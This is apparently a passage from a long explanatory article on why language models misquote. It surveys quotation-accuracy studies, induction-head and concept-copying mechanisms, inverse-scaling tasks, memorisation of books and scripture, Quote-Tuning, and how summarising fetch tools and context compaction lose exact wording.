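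The method would probably do less for ordinary quotation. A quotation can start anywhere in a paragraph and appear anywhere in the answer, so the number of columns between the two varies just as the distance did before. Most prose also repeats little text exactly, which makes context matching more reliable. Legal boilerplate may be an exception, since a contract can use the same phrase in several clauses and continue it differently each time.

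### Short quotations by recent models

*Verifiable by Construction* (Jiashuo Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study of 14 models, is a better guide to everyday quoting than tests that use a JSON object full of contract clauses or a thousand zeros and ones. The researchers gave each model sections of four clinical guidelines, on subjects such as blood pressure and diabetes, and asked 222 questions. The prompt required the model to support every clinical claim with a short quotation copied verbatim from a named section. Software then looked for each quotation in that section.

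| Model | Quotations | Average length (characters) | Same characters | Looser match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 194 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 176 | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 152 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 717 | 183 | 93.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 450 | 208 | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 162 | 44.8% | 69.0% |

The looser match ignores capitalisation, spacing, the style of dashes and apostrophes, and the guideline's reference numbers, and it allows omissions if they are marked. This is close to the standard readers expect of a written quotation. Eleven of the 14 models met it at least 94 percent of the time, and the other three were all lightweight models.

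DeepSeek V4 Pro passed on 99 percent of its quotations in the guideline task, compared with 56 percent of its contract answers in the other study. The guideline task was easier because the quotations were only a sentence or so long, the software judged each one separately, and the model chose what to quote and where to stop, so it could not make a boundary error. Any accurate quotation that a model attributed to the wrong section also counted as a failure, so the miscopying rate may be lower than the table shows.

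A model with no failures in 682 quotations could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.4 percent (at 95 percent confidence, if failures are independent). Longer quotations would also be harder. GPT-5.4's quotations averaged 38 tokens, at about four characters per token. Its looser score of 97.4 percent would extrapolate to about 87 percent for quotations of 200 tokens. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives about 16 percent.

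Exact quotations often did not fully support the claims they accompanied. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent of the claims. In one case, it advised starting low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but the words it quoted did not include that detail.

Two smaller tests found more rewording. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a tool that finds scientific evidence and personal anecdotes related to people's health posts. Of 621 quotations it produced, 480 (77 percent) matched their sources directly, 121 (19 percent) were close paraphrases, and 20 were neither. The researchers counted both direct matches and close paraphrases as faithful, which gave a rate of 97 percent, but the paraphrases are misquotations by the verbatim standard.

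In the other test, models drafted education plans for individual pupils from parent-teacher interviews in Traditional Chinese. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted the parents verbatim 95 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 only 47 percent, or 59 percent if punctuation is ignored. The test covered only ten interviews, and spoken Chinese may be harder to quote than an English guideline. The prompt also asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words without saying that quotations had to be exact. The guideline prompt, under which GPT-5.4 scored 97 percent, required verbatim copying. GPT-5.4 may therefore have paraphrased words it could have copied.

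## How does a model copy, and when does it paraphrase instead?

Some components of a language model copy exact tokens from a source into an answer, while others copy the meaning of a word or name. When researchers disabled the token-copying components in small models, the models paraphrased a sentence that they had otherwise copied word for word. This may explain why models misquote, but nobody appears to have traced a misquotation to these components in a model with all its components working.

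### How induction heads copy a phrase

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that work separately. Some of these, called induction heads, find earlier text that matches the current text and make the model more likely to produce what came next. Researchers at Anthropic first described them in models with only two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in larger models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

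One of their examples is the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In the simplest models, two heads in different layers work together to continue it:

1. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these records. The record at "sat" matches, so the head attends to "sat".
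3. The induction head raises the logit of "sat".
4. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps promote "on", and so on to the end of the phrase.

A model with one layer can't do this, because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head.

The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so a model can copy an encryption key it has never seen. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on random sequences, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The procedure is less reliable when the same run of tokens occurs in several places, as Wen and colleagues found with repetitive strings. An induction head also only raises the logit of the token to be copied, and another token may still end up with a higher logit.

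The evidence for this mechanism is strongest in small models, where Olsson and colleagues could switch heads off and observe the effect. For large models, they had mostly correlations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex as models gain layers. Larger models also use more heads for it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights.

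### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Token-by-token copying can't explain how a model translates a word from its context, since the translation may share no tokens with the original. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have a second set of induction heads for such tasks, called concept induction heads. These copy the meaning of a whole word or name, even if it consists of several tokens, whereas token induction heads copy the next token.

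The name "dual-route" comes from psychology. Some psychologists think people read by two parallel routes, one that converts letters into sounds and one that goes directly from a written word to its meaning. Damage to the first route can cause deep dyslexia. One patient with a brain injury read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school", so he evidently understood roughly what the words meant but could not sound them out.

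To find the two kinds of heads, Feucht and colleagues used a technique called patching, in which researchers record the output of one component while the model reads one text and insert it while the model reads another. Suppose the model splits the bird name "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers prepared two prompts:

- **Clean prompt.** A run of random tokens, then "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w". A model that copies should continue with "ax".
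- **Corrupted prompt.** The same text after the line break, but with different random tokens before it. "Waxwing" appears nowhere, so the model has nothing to copy.

They then took a single head's output from the clean prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted prompt. The next token after that position is "w", followed by "ax". A head that carried only the next token would help the model write "w" but not "ax". If the probability of "ax" rises, the head may be carrying the whole concept.

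The concept copying score of a head h is the average rise over 1,024 names and other concepts:

concept score(h) = average over c of [P(c₂ | h patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted)]

Here c is a concept and c₂ is its second token, such as "ax". For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the concept with random tokens r and measured the probability of the first one, r₁:

token score(h) = average over r of [P(r₁ | h patched) − P(r₁ | corrupted)]

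A head could get a high concept score by copying several tokens at once without representing any meaning. To test for this, Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second of the random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third the size of those for concepts, which suggests that the heads carry meaningful units and not just lists of tokens.

The scores are small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which is perhaps unsurprising for one head among 1,024 in a prompt that otherwise contains no trace of the concept. The scores are more useful for ranking the heads than for showing how much each one matters.

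The two kinds of heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token to write. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where earlier research had found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word. But one of the strongest token heads also attends to "ane".

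Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. All four are base models with roughly 7 or 8 billion weights, trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants.

### What happens without each kind of head

To find out what the heads do, the researchers removed them, a procedure called ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average output on unrelated documents, so that it no longer carried information about the text at hand. They then gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. Depending on the task, the second list repeated the words, capitalised them, translated them into English, or gave synonyms or antonyms. In one task the "words" were random tokens. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

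| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Capitalising | Little affected | Little affected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little affected | Accuracy drops |

A model needs its token heads to copy nonsense, because nonsense has no meaning to copy, and its concept heads to translate, because a translation's tokens differ from the source's. It can copy ordinary English words with either kind of head.

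A further experiment shows why the concept route is risky for quotation. The researchers took the output of the concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The concept heads had therefore carried a meaning that the model could express in either language, and a meaning that general can't fully determine the wording, even within one language.

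Copying English words still worked without the token heads, probably because each item was a single word and the word itself was usually the most direct way to express its meaning. (The researchers also scored only the first token of each word.) A model has more freedom with a sentence, since it can change the word order, use another preposition or leave out a phrase while keeping most of the meaning.

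Feucht and colleagues tried this with a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* that includes the words "reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The intact Llama-2-7b copied the sentence exactly. With its top 32 token heads removed, it dropped "not without pleasure", changed "comments to" into "comments on" and "in many cases" into "many times", and moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end. The result is a fluent paraphrase that keeps much of the original vocabulary, as a typical altered quotation does.

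The other models did worse. OLMo-2-7b wrote, "I have read his lines again, and I have not found them without pleasure", which changes what Nabokov's narrator enjoys from his own comments to the poet's lines. Pythia-6.9b had the narrator find his comments "in general, true", which is not in the original. When only 16 heads were removed and more of the opening was supplied, Pythia copied almost perfectly, moving just one phrase.

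The evidence for paraphrase is a handful of examples like these, and Feucht and colleagues do not report how often the models paraphrased over a large set of sentences. They chose to remove 32 heads because doing so showed the effect without stopping the models from copying altogether. Other examples turned out differently. When asked to repeat a numbered word list, Llama-2-7b made up sentences containing the words, Llama-3-8b copied the words but dropped the numbers, and the other two models copied none of them. With a short Python program, only Llama-3-8b produced a rewrite that did the same job as the original. Counting paraphrases over hundreds of sentences, and comparing the result with removing 32 randomly chosen heads, would be a much stronger test of whether losing token heads specifically causes paraphrase.

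The split between the two routes also varies by model. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads damaged nonsense copying too. In Pythia, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, which should have been unaffected. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two routes may not have fully separated.

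### How a usual phrase can beat the source

An intact model still has its token heads, so it must misquote for some other reason. The heads may promote the right token, but too weakly for it to outrank the word that usually comes next in English.

The *Pale Fire* sentence has a good example, because "comments on his lines" is much more usual than "comments to his lines". Suppose that, before any copying, "on" has a logit of 4 and "to" has a logit of 1. If copying adds 5 to the logit of "to", the source's word wins by 6 to 4. If copying adds only 2, it loses by 3 to 4. (The numbers are invented, and in a real model the two influences don't add up this neatly.)

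In the terms that Zhang and colleagues used, the margins in these two cases are 2 and −1. With only two candidates and a temperature of 1, the softmax formula reduces to

P(source's word) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

| Word in the source | Boost from copying | Rival's lead before copying | Margin | Probability of the source's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to" after "comments" | 5 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| "to" after "comments" | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
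| "myself" after "caught" | 2 | −3 | 5 | 99% |

In the last row, the source's word is also the one a reader would expect, so it had a lead of 3 before any copying. Even weak copying gives the right word almost every time. A model could therefore copy weakly throughout a passage and still get most of it right, with mistakes mainly at the unusual words, which are often what made the passage worth quoting.

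The model can also recover after a mistake. Once it has written "on his", its induction heads can match "his" in the source and promote the correct next word, "lines", so the sentence continues as before with only one word changed.

Not every slip fits this explanation. In the random string where Qwen3-8B wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv", the margin fell just below zero at that token, as the explanation predicts. But "IPv", the usual abbreviation for a version of the Internet Protocol, is if anything the more familiar spelling, so ordinary expectations should have helped the model copy it correctly.

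### Tests with errors and altered sayings

Researchers have tested this competition more directly by asking models to write something that their training makes unlikely. Several of these tests came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, two of which are relevant to quotation.

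Resisting Correction tests whether models can repeat a sentence that contains an error or an altered phrase, such as "larger language models will follow prios over directions". The prompt contains an instruction to repeat the sentence and two examples of correct repetition. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "prios", which is in the source, and "priors", the correct spelling. Small models usually gave the source's version the higher probability, but larger ones failed to do so more often. Training models to follow instructions tended to increase these failures.

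The Memo Trap test asks for a variation on a familiar saying. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins it with "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose "heavy" or "fonder" as the next word. GPT-4 scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test is not entirely fair, because a model could write "fonder" and still end the sentence with "heavy".

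McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations from training and so rely less on the prompt. But the trend didn't always continue with size. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports the accuracy of four versions of Google's PaLM model:

| Weights | Resisting Correction | Memo Trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 55% |
| 8 billion | 73% | 34% |
| 62 billion | 77% | 31% |
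| 540 billion | 83% | 40% |

The largest PaLM did better than the 8-billion-parameter version on both tasks but worse than the smallest. On Resisting Correction, it still chose the "corrected" wording about one time in six.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found a similar influence on tasks with only one right answer. In one of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to swap each article in a sentence with the word before it, and both did better when the correct output was likely text. When GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51 percent if the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent if it was an unlikely sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). These tasks require more than copying, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in quotation, but they are consistent with a similar effect there.

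Later models that reason before answering did better. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated four of the tasks with OpenAI's o1, which made far fewer errors but was still more accurate when the answer was a probable piece of text. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and varied how long they reasoned. All three improved with more reasoning on Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

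These models are old, and their error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. In the September 2026 test with medical guidelines, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 copied nearly every quotation exactly, so the source's wording must almost always have outweighed more familiar alternatives. Guidelines use fairly conventional language, though, and a source full of misspellings, odd phrasing and altered proverbs would be a harder test.

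### Do these heads cause ordinary misquotations?

The ablations show that a model can paraphrase when it loses its token heads, but they don't show that an intact model misquotes because its token heads are too weak. Such a model might paraphrase because the prompt reads like a request for a paraphrase, or because its later training rewarded rewording.

Follow-up work hasn't settled this. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied what the two kinds of heads in Llama-2-7b extract from the model's internal representations of words. These representations are lists of numbers, so the researchers could add and subtract them. Subtracting Greece from Athens and adding China, for example, should give something close to Beijing. This gave the right word up to 80 percent of the time when the researchers first filtered the representations through the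 concept heads, compared with 47 percent without the filter. The token heads worked better for sums about spelling and grammar, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which should give "dancing". This is further evidence that the two kinds of heads carry different information, but the paper does not examine misquotation.

Other groups have applied the distinction to different problems. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied when a model repeats an item in a list of alternatives, using the Llama-2-7b induction heads that Feucht and colleagues identified. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found heads that copied what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token in a novel. It describes their behaviour as consistent with a separate token route, but this evidence comes from observing the heads, not removing them.

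*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the routes compete in intact models. The study gave instruction-tuned models short texts about two people. In one, a technician is "he" and a customer, mentioned afterwards, is "she", and the model must choose the right pronoun for the technician. If it copies the most recent pronoun, it wrongly answers "she", but if it retrieves the technician together with his pronoun, it answers "he".

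Trinley and colleagues looked for the heads behind each strategy, removed them, and tested each model on 50 new examples. Removing 11 concept heads cut the accuracy of the smallest OLMo-2 model from 94 to 16 percent, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token head raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent, apparently because that head had been promoting the most recent pronoun over the right one. Llama-3.1-8B also improved without its token heads, but the other four models did not. Removing Llama's concept heads hardly changed its accuracy.

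So the two routes can compete in at least some undamaged models. But the token route causes the error in this task, whereas it should prevent errors in quotation. The study also covers a choice among three words (he, she or they), which is far simpler than copying a sentence.

Tracing a misquotation would first require knowing what kind of copying error it was. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) distinguishes two parts of copying, selecting a source and transferring its content. A model can lose its place and attend to the wrong text, or it can attend to the right text but fail to transfer the wording and write a synonym. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) points out that earlier copying tests, including those by Wen and Zhang and their colleagues, did not measure loss of place separately from other errors, and it introduces a measure that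 does.

A direct test would start with many misquotations that an intact model made with the source in its context. At each wrong word, researchers could check whether the token heads attended to the right word in the source and how much they raised its logit. They could then strengthen those heads and see whether the model quoted correctly. If it did, and strengthening random heads had no such effect, weak token copying would be a cause of the errors. Outside researchers could do this with Llama or Qwen, whose weights are public, but not with the version of ChatGPT that Benj Edwards used.

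## What happens when a model quotes from its training data?

A model can quote some famous passages exactly without having them in its context. It retains the wording of most other text too weakly to quote it, and may invent a quotation instead.

A model without the source in its context can quote a sentence exactly only if it memorized the wording during training. Induction heads are little help, because they copy from earlier text in the context, and the passage isn't in that text.

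A model's ability to copy a passage from its prompt is no evidence that it has memorised the passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data is public, to repeat 3,000 passages from that data and 3,000 that were not in it. When the prompt included the text, the model repeated both kinds at the same rate.

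### How much of a book a model retains

Researchers usually measure recall from training by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. These models were versions that only continue text, so the limits that companies place on chatbots reproducing copyrighted text did not apply.

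The researchers supplied 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would write the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters throughout the book. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one exact continuation in a thousand attempts. This threshold is fairly strict, because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average to reach it. In a novel from 2025, too recent for Llama 3.1's training data, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability of even one in a quadrillion.

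Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, with some striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two novels falls within passages of at least the stated probability. All three models had both books in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
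| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B could write out the first *Harry Potter* book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 (1 would be identical). Most differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

A model's average recall rate is a poor guide to whether it can quote a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

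### Famous lines, predictable text and rare text

Between 2021 and 2023, Katherine Lee, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues found that models reproduce more training text when it occurs many times in the data, when the model is larger, and when the prompt includes more of the passage. The results of the 2025 book tests are mostly consistent with this. With 50 tokens of prompt, about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* counted as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, but with 800 tokens, nearly 80 percent did. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quotation usually supplies none of its words, so the model's task is probably harder than in either test.

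How much of a book a model memorises depends on more than the model's size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while two similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4 and 6 percent. Differences in training data and methods presumably explain much of the gap.

The effect of repetition is clearest in Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could continue only four short passages. These were famous quotations that the book includes, among them verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The model had very likely learned them from other sources.

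*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts memorised text by how a model might have come to reproduce it. It counts a passage as memorised if a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, writes the next 32 exactly.

- **Recitation** covers text with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences. It made up most of what the models had memorised.
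- **Reconstruction** covers text that follows a simple template, such as a repeated phrase or a numbered sequence. A model can complete it without ever having seen it.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, meaning text that is neither common nor built on such a template. Its share rose from 4.5 percent of memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.3 percent in the largest.

Quoting a well-known line calls for recitation, which gives the best chance of exact wording. Quoting a sentence from an interview that appeared on one website would require recollection, and nobody can yet predict well which rare passages a model will retain. Much of the recollected prose was legal or liturgical, and Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the models had learned the small differences between versions of the same text, such as translations of scripture.

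A model can also reproduce a passage it hasn't memorized by guessing predictable wording. In the July 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles published later. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall could be guessing. At 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, which suggests that a model can sometimes guess a short quotation but almost never a long one.

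### How much exact match misses

A model that has memorised a passage doesn't always reproduce every token. Researchers use edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) to count close versions. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. "Comments on his lines" is one substitution away from "comments to his lines". If a model adds a word near the start of a passage, a position-by-position comparison marks everything after it as wrong, whereas edit distance counts one insertion.

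Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, called a 50-token continuation near-verbatim if it was within five token edits of the source. The probability of getting such a version is the sum over all of them:

P(near-verbatim) = Σ P(v | prompt), for every continuation v with edit distance(v, source) ≤ 5

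Nobody can calculate this sum in full, since there are more than a trillion ways to change just two tokens out of 50. The researchers instead searched for the most probable continuations, keeping 20 partial texts at each step. They then added up the probabilities of the continuations that were close enough, which gives a lower bound on the full sum.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent chance of writing the exact words but at least a 72 percent chance of writing a near-verbatim version. At a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the most likely next token, it would have written one of the inexact versions every time.

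On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the share that counted as recalled depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Exact | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the token with the highest logit | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Count passages with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, at the top left, finds less than a quarter of the passages the broadest one finds. For Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 of 4,324 recalled passages (37 percent) reached the threshold only when near-verbatim versions were included.

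Neither count quite matches the verbatim standard for quotations. Exact match rejects a passage even when every word is right and the only change is a space after a dash, as in "money— that" for "money—that", which was a typical edit. But Cooper and colleagues also found changes in spelling and minor changes in syntax, some of which would make a quotation inaccurate. Edit distance also ignores meaning, so deleting "not" from "I'm not upset" counts as a single edit.

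### Scripture as a test

Scripture suits this kind of test because its wording is fixed, experts can check it, and believers care about every word. For a 2025 research competition they organised, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (*IslamicEval 2025*) put 251 questions about Islam to six models and told them to cite evidence from the Qur'an and from hadiths, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Experts in Islamic studies marked every quotation as correct or incorrect.

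| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| The same, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

Gemma with retrieval could look up relevant texts and read them in its context, so its score partly measures copying. The other models had to rely on their weights. ALLaM and Llama are about the same size, but ALLaM was built for Arabic, and its training presumably included far more of these texts. Every model did better on the Qur'an than on hadiths. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the Qur'an being short and standardised, while the hadith collections are much larger and more variable.

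Llama didn't quote less because it knew less. It offered 797 verses, of which only about 38 were correct.

Teams then competed to build systems that deal with such errors. The best system for locating quotations scored 90 percent on a measure that balances missed text against false alarms. The best system for checking quotations judged 90 percent of them correctly, compared with 70 percent for calling every quotation correct. Correcting the errors was much harder. The best team got 68.2 percent right, while declaring every error impossible to correct would have scored 67.5 percent.

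That last figure means about two-thirds of the wrong quotations had no valid correction, so they were apparently fabricated rather than altered. It may overstate fabrication somewhat, because the experts checked hadiths against only six authoritative collections and could have marked a genuine hadith from another collection as wrong.

Larger commercial models recall the Qur'an better than small open models, but still not reliably. *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content* (Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best commercial models reproduced verses exactly up to 69 percent of the time, while most small open models did so less than 1 percent of the time. The Bible may be no easier to quote, since a model can mix up its many translations. The head of the Bible app YouVersion told Premier Christian News that the best model misquotes it at least 15 percent of the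 time and some models as much as 60 percent. Those figures come from an interview and are less solid than the Qur'an test results.

### The right style with the wrong words

Suppose someone asks for a quotation about inflation from a well-known economist. The model's weights may hold her opinions, her favourite terms and how blunt she tends to be, all of which make some words more likely than others. After writing an opening quotation mark, the model keeps choosing likely words and produces a sentence that she could have said. If the weights don't hold an actual sentence of hers strongly enough, the quotation is fabricated.

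An author's views and style still leave many possible wordings for a sentence. If only three words were equally plausible at each point, a 20-word sentence would have about 3.5 billion possible versions (3 to the power of 20), and at most one would match the original.

In the July 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, training on an author's earlier work gave a model practically no help in predicting the exact words of a later book. For each of four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found a book by the same author that came out after training had ended. Two of the pairs belonged to the same series and shared characters. The researchers excluded quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe in the *Hunger Games* prequel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. No remaining 50-token passage had a probability above about 10⁻²¹, even when the model was given the preceding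 50 tokens. At a thousand attempts a second, a model would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of producing a passage with that probability.

A model can also retain traces of a passage without being able to quote it. Llama assigned higher probabilities to passages covering 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* than to anything in the matching new book, so it had evidently memorised some of their wording. But only 12.3 percent of the book was in passages that Llama would probably write exactly within 100,000 attempts, and a user typically makes one attempt.

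This would explain why some invented wording seems right even to the person supposedly quoted, as with the false half of Lee McIntyre's quotation in Rosenbaum's book. An editor who knows the speaker's opinions well may be less likely to question it.

### Training a model to quote more

If a model's weights already contain some exact wording, further training might get the model to use more of it. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Verifiable by Design* with Quote-Tuning, a method that rewards a model for reusing text from a trusted collection, in this case Wikipedia.

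They needed a fast way to check whether a string of characters occurs in Wikipedia, and used a Bloom filter, a compact index that answers yes or no without storing the text itself. Each answer then gets a score, called QUIP, which is the share of its 25-character strings that the index contains:

QUIP(answer) = 25-character strings found in Wikipedia / all 25-character strings in the answer

The strings overlap, each starting one character after the last. Training then takes three steps:

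1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. Software picks two answers of similar length, one with a clearly higher QUIP score than the other.
3. A standard training method, direct preference optimization, makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other one.

The third step minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] )

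Here a is the answer that quotes more and b is the other. π is an answer's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour a over b more strongly than the original did. No person has to rate the answers, and the trained model answers without looking anything up.

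Training raised the average QUIP score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 34.9 to 54.5 percent on questions that people had typed into Google, a relative gain of 56 percent. Telling the original model to use only information from Wikipedia had almost no effect (36.2 percent). Selecting the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the original model raised the average to 50.4 percent, but took much more computation. The trained model's relative gain was 54 percent on questions from a Reddit forum, which were not part of the training. The newer Llama 3.1 8B gained only 30 percent. Across all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 130 percent.

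One question was who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball. The original model's answer was LeBron James. After Quote-Tuning, its answer was Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, which is correct, and it used Wikipedia's words that he "won the award a record six times". The answer had no quotation marks around those words, so by the EBU's standards they are an unmarked quotation.

A higher score doesn't make any particular quotation exact. Suppose Shambaugh's post were in the trusted collection and a model quoted him as writing, "I'm now upset and you can contact me anonymously if you'd like." The sentence has 39 strings of 25 characters, and changing "not" to "now" affects only the first seven. The other 32 still match, so a quotation that reverses his meaning scores 82 percent. A model could also join genuine strings from different articles into a sentence that nobody wrote. (Checking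 a whole quotation against a collection is a stricter test than QUIP.)

A perfect match also does not identify the speaker, because the Bloom filter does not record which article a string came from, and the string may be a quotation from someone else within that article.

Models get attribution wrong often enough that it needs its own tests. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that AI answers about Islam left out hadith numbers, scholars' names and other source details considerably more often than they made up facts. A model can also quote the text of a hadith exactly but misidentify both the chain of people who passed it down and the book it comes from. IslamicEval 2026's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* now asks competing systems to treat the text, the chain and the book as separate parts of a citation.

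## Do instructions, settings and software cause paraphrase?

A model that copies well can still misquote because of the software around it. Some programs give the model a summary in place of the source, and some lower the scores of words that have already appeared. Companies also instruct models not to copy, and training can reward rewording. The evidence is strongest for the simplest cause, that the model never receives the source's exact words.

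### When the wording never arrives

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads web pages with a tool called WebFetch. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main model doesn't receive the full text of most pages. It sends a question, and a second run of a model reads the page and returns only its reply. Anthropic also sells direct access to its models, where the fetching tool gives Claude the page's full text, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in how well they quote the same page.

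A model can also lose wording that it once had. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, many programs replace the older part with a model-written summary, a step developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents do this, and OpenAI's agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option for developers to keep recent turns word for word, but the older ones still become a summary.

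Suppose a reporter asks an agent about Scott Shambaugh's post and later wants a quotation from it. (Shambaugh's sentence is real and the rest of this example is invented.)

| Step | Text that the step passes on | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The web page | I'm not upset and you can contact me anonymously if you'd like. | Exact |
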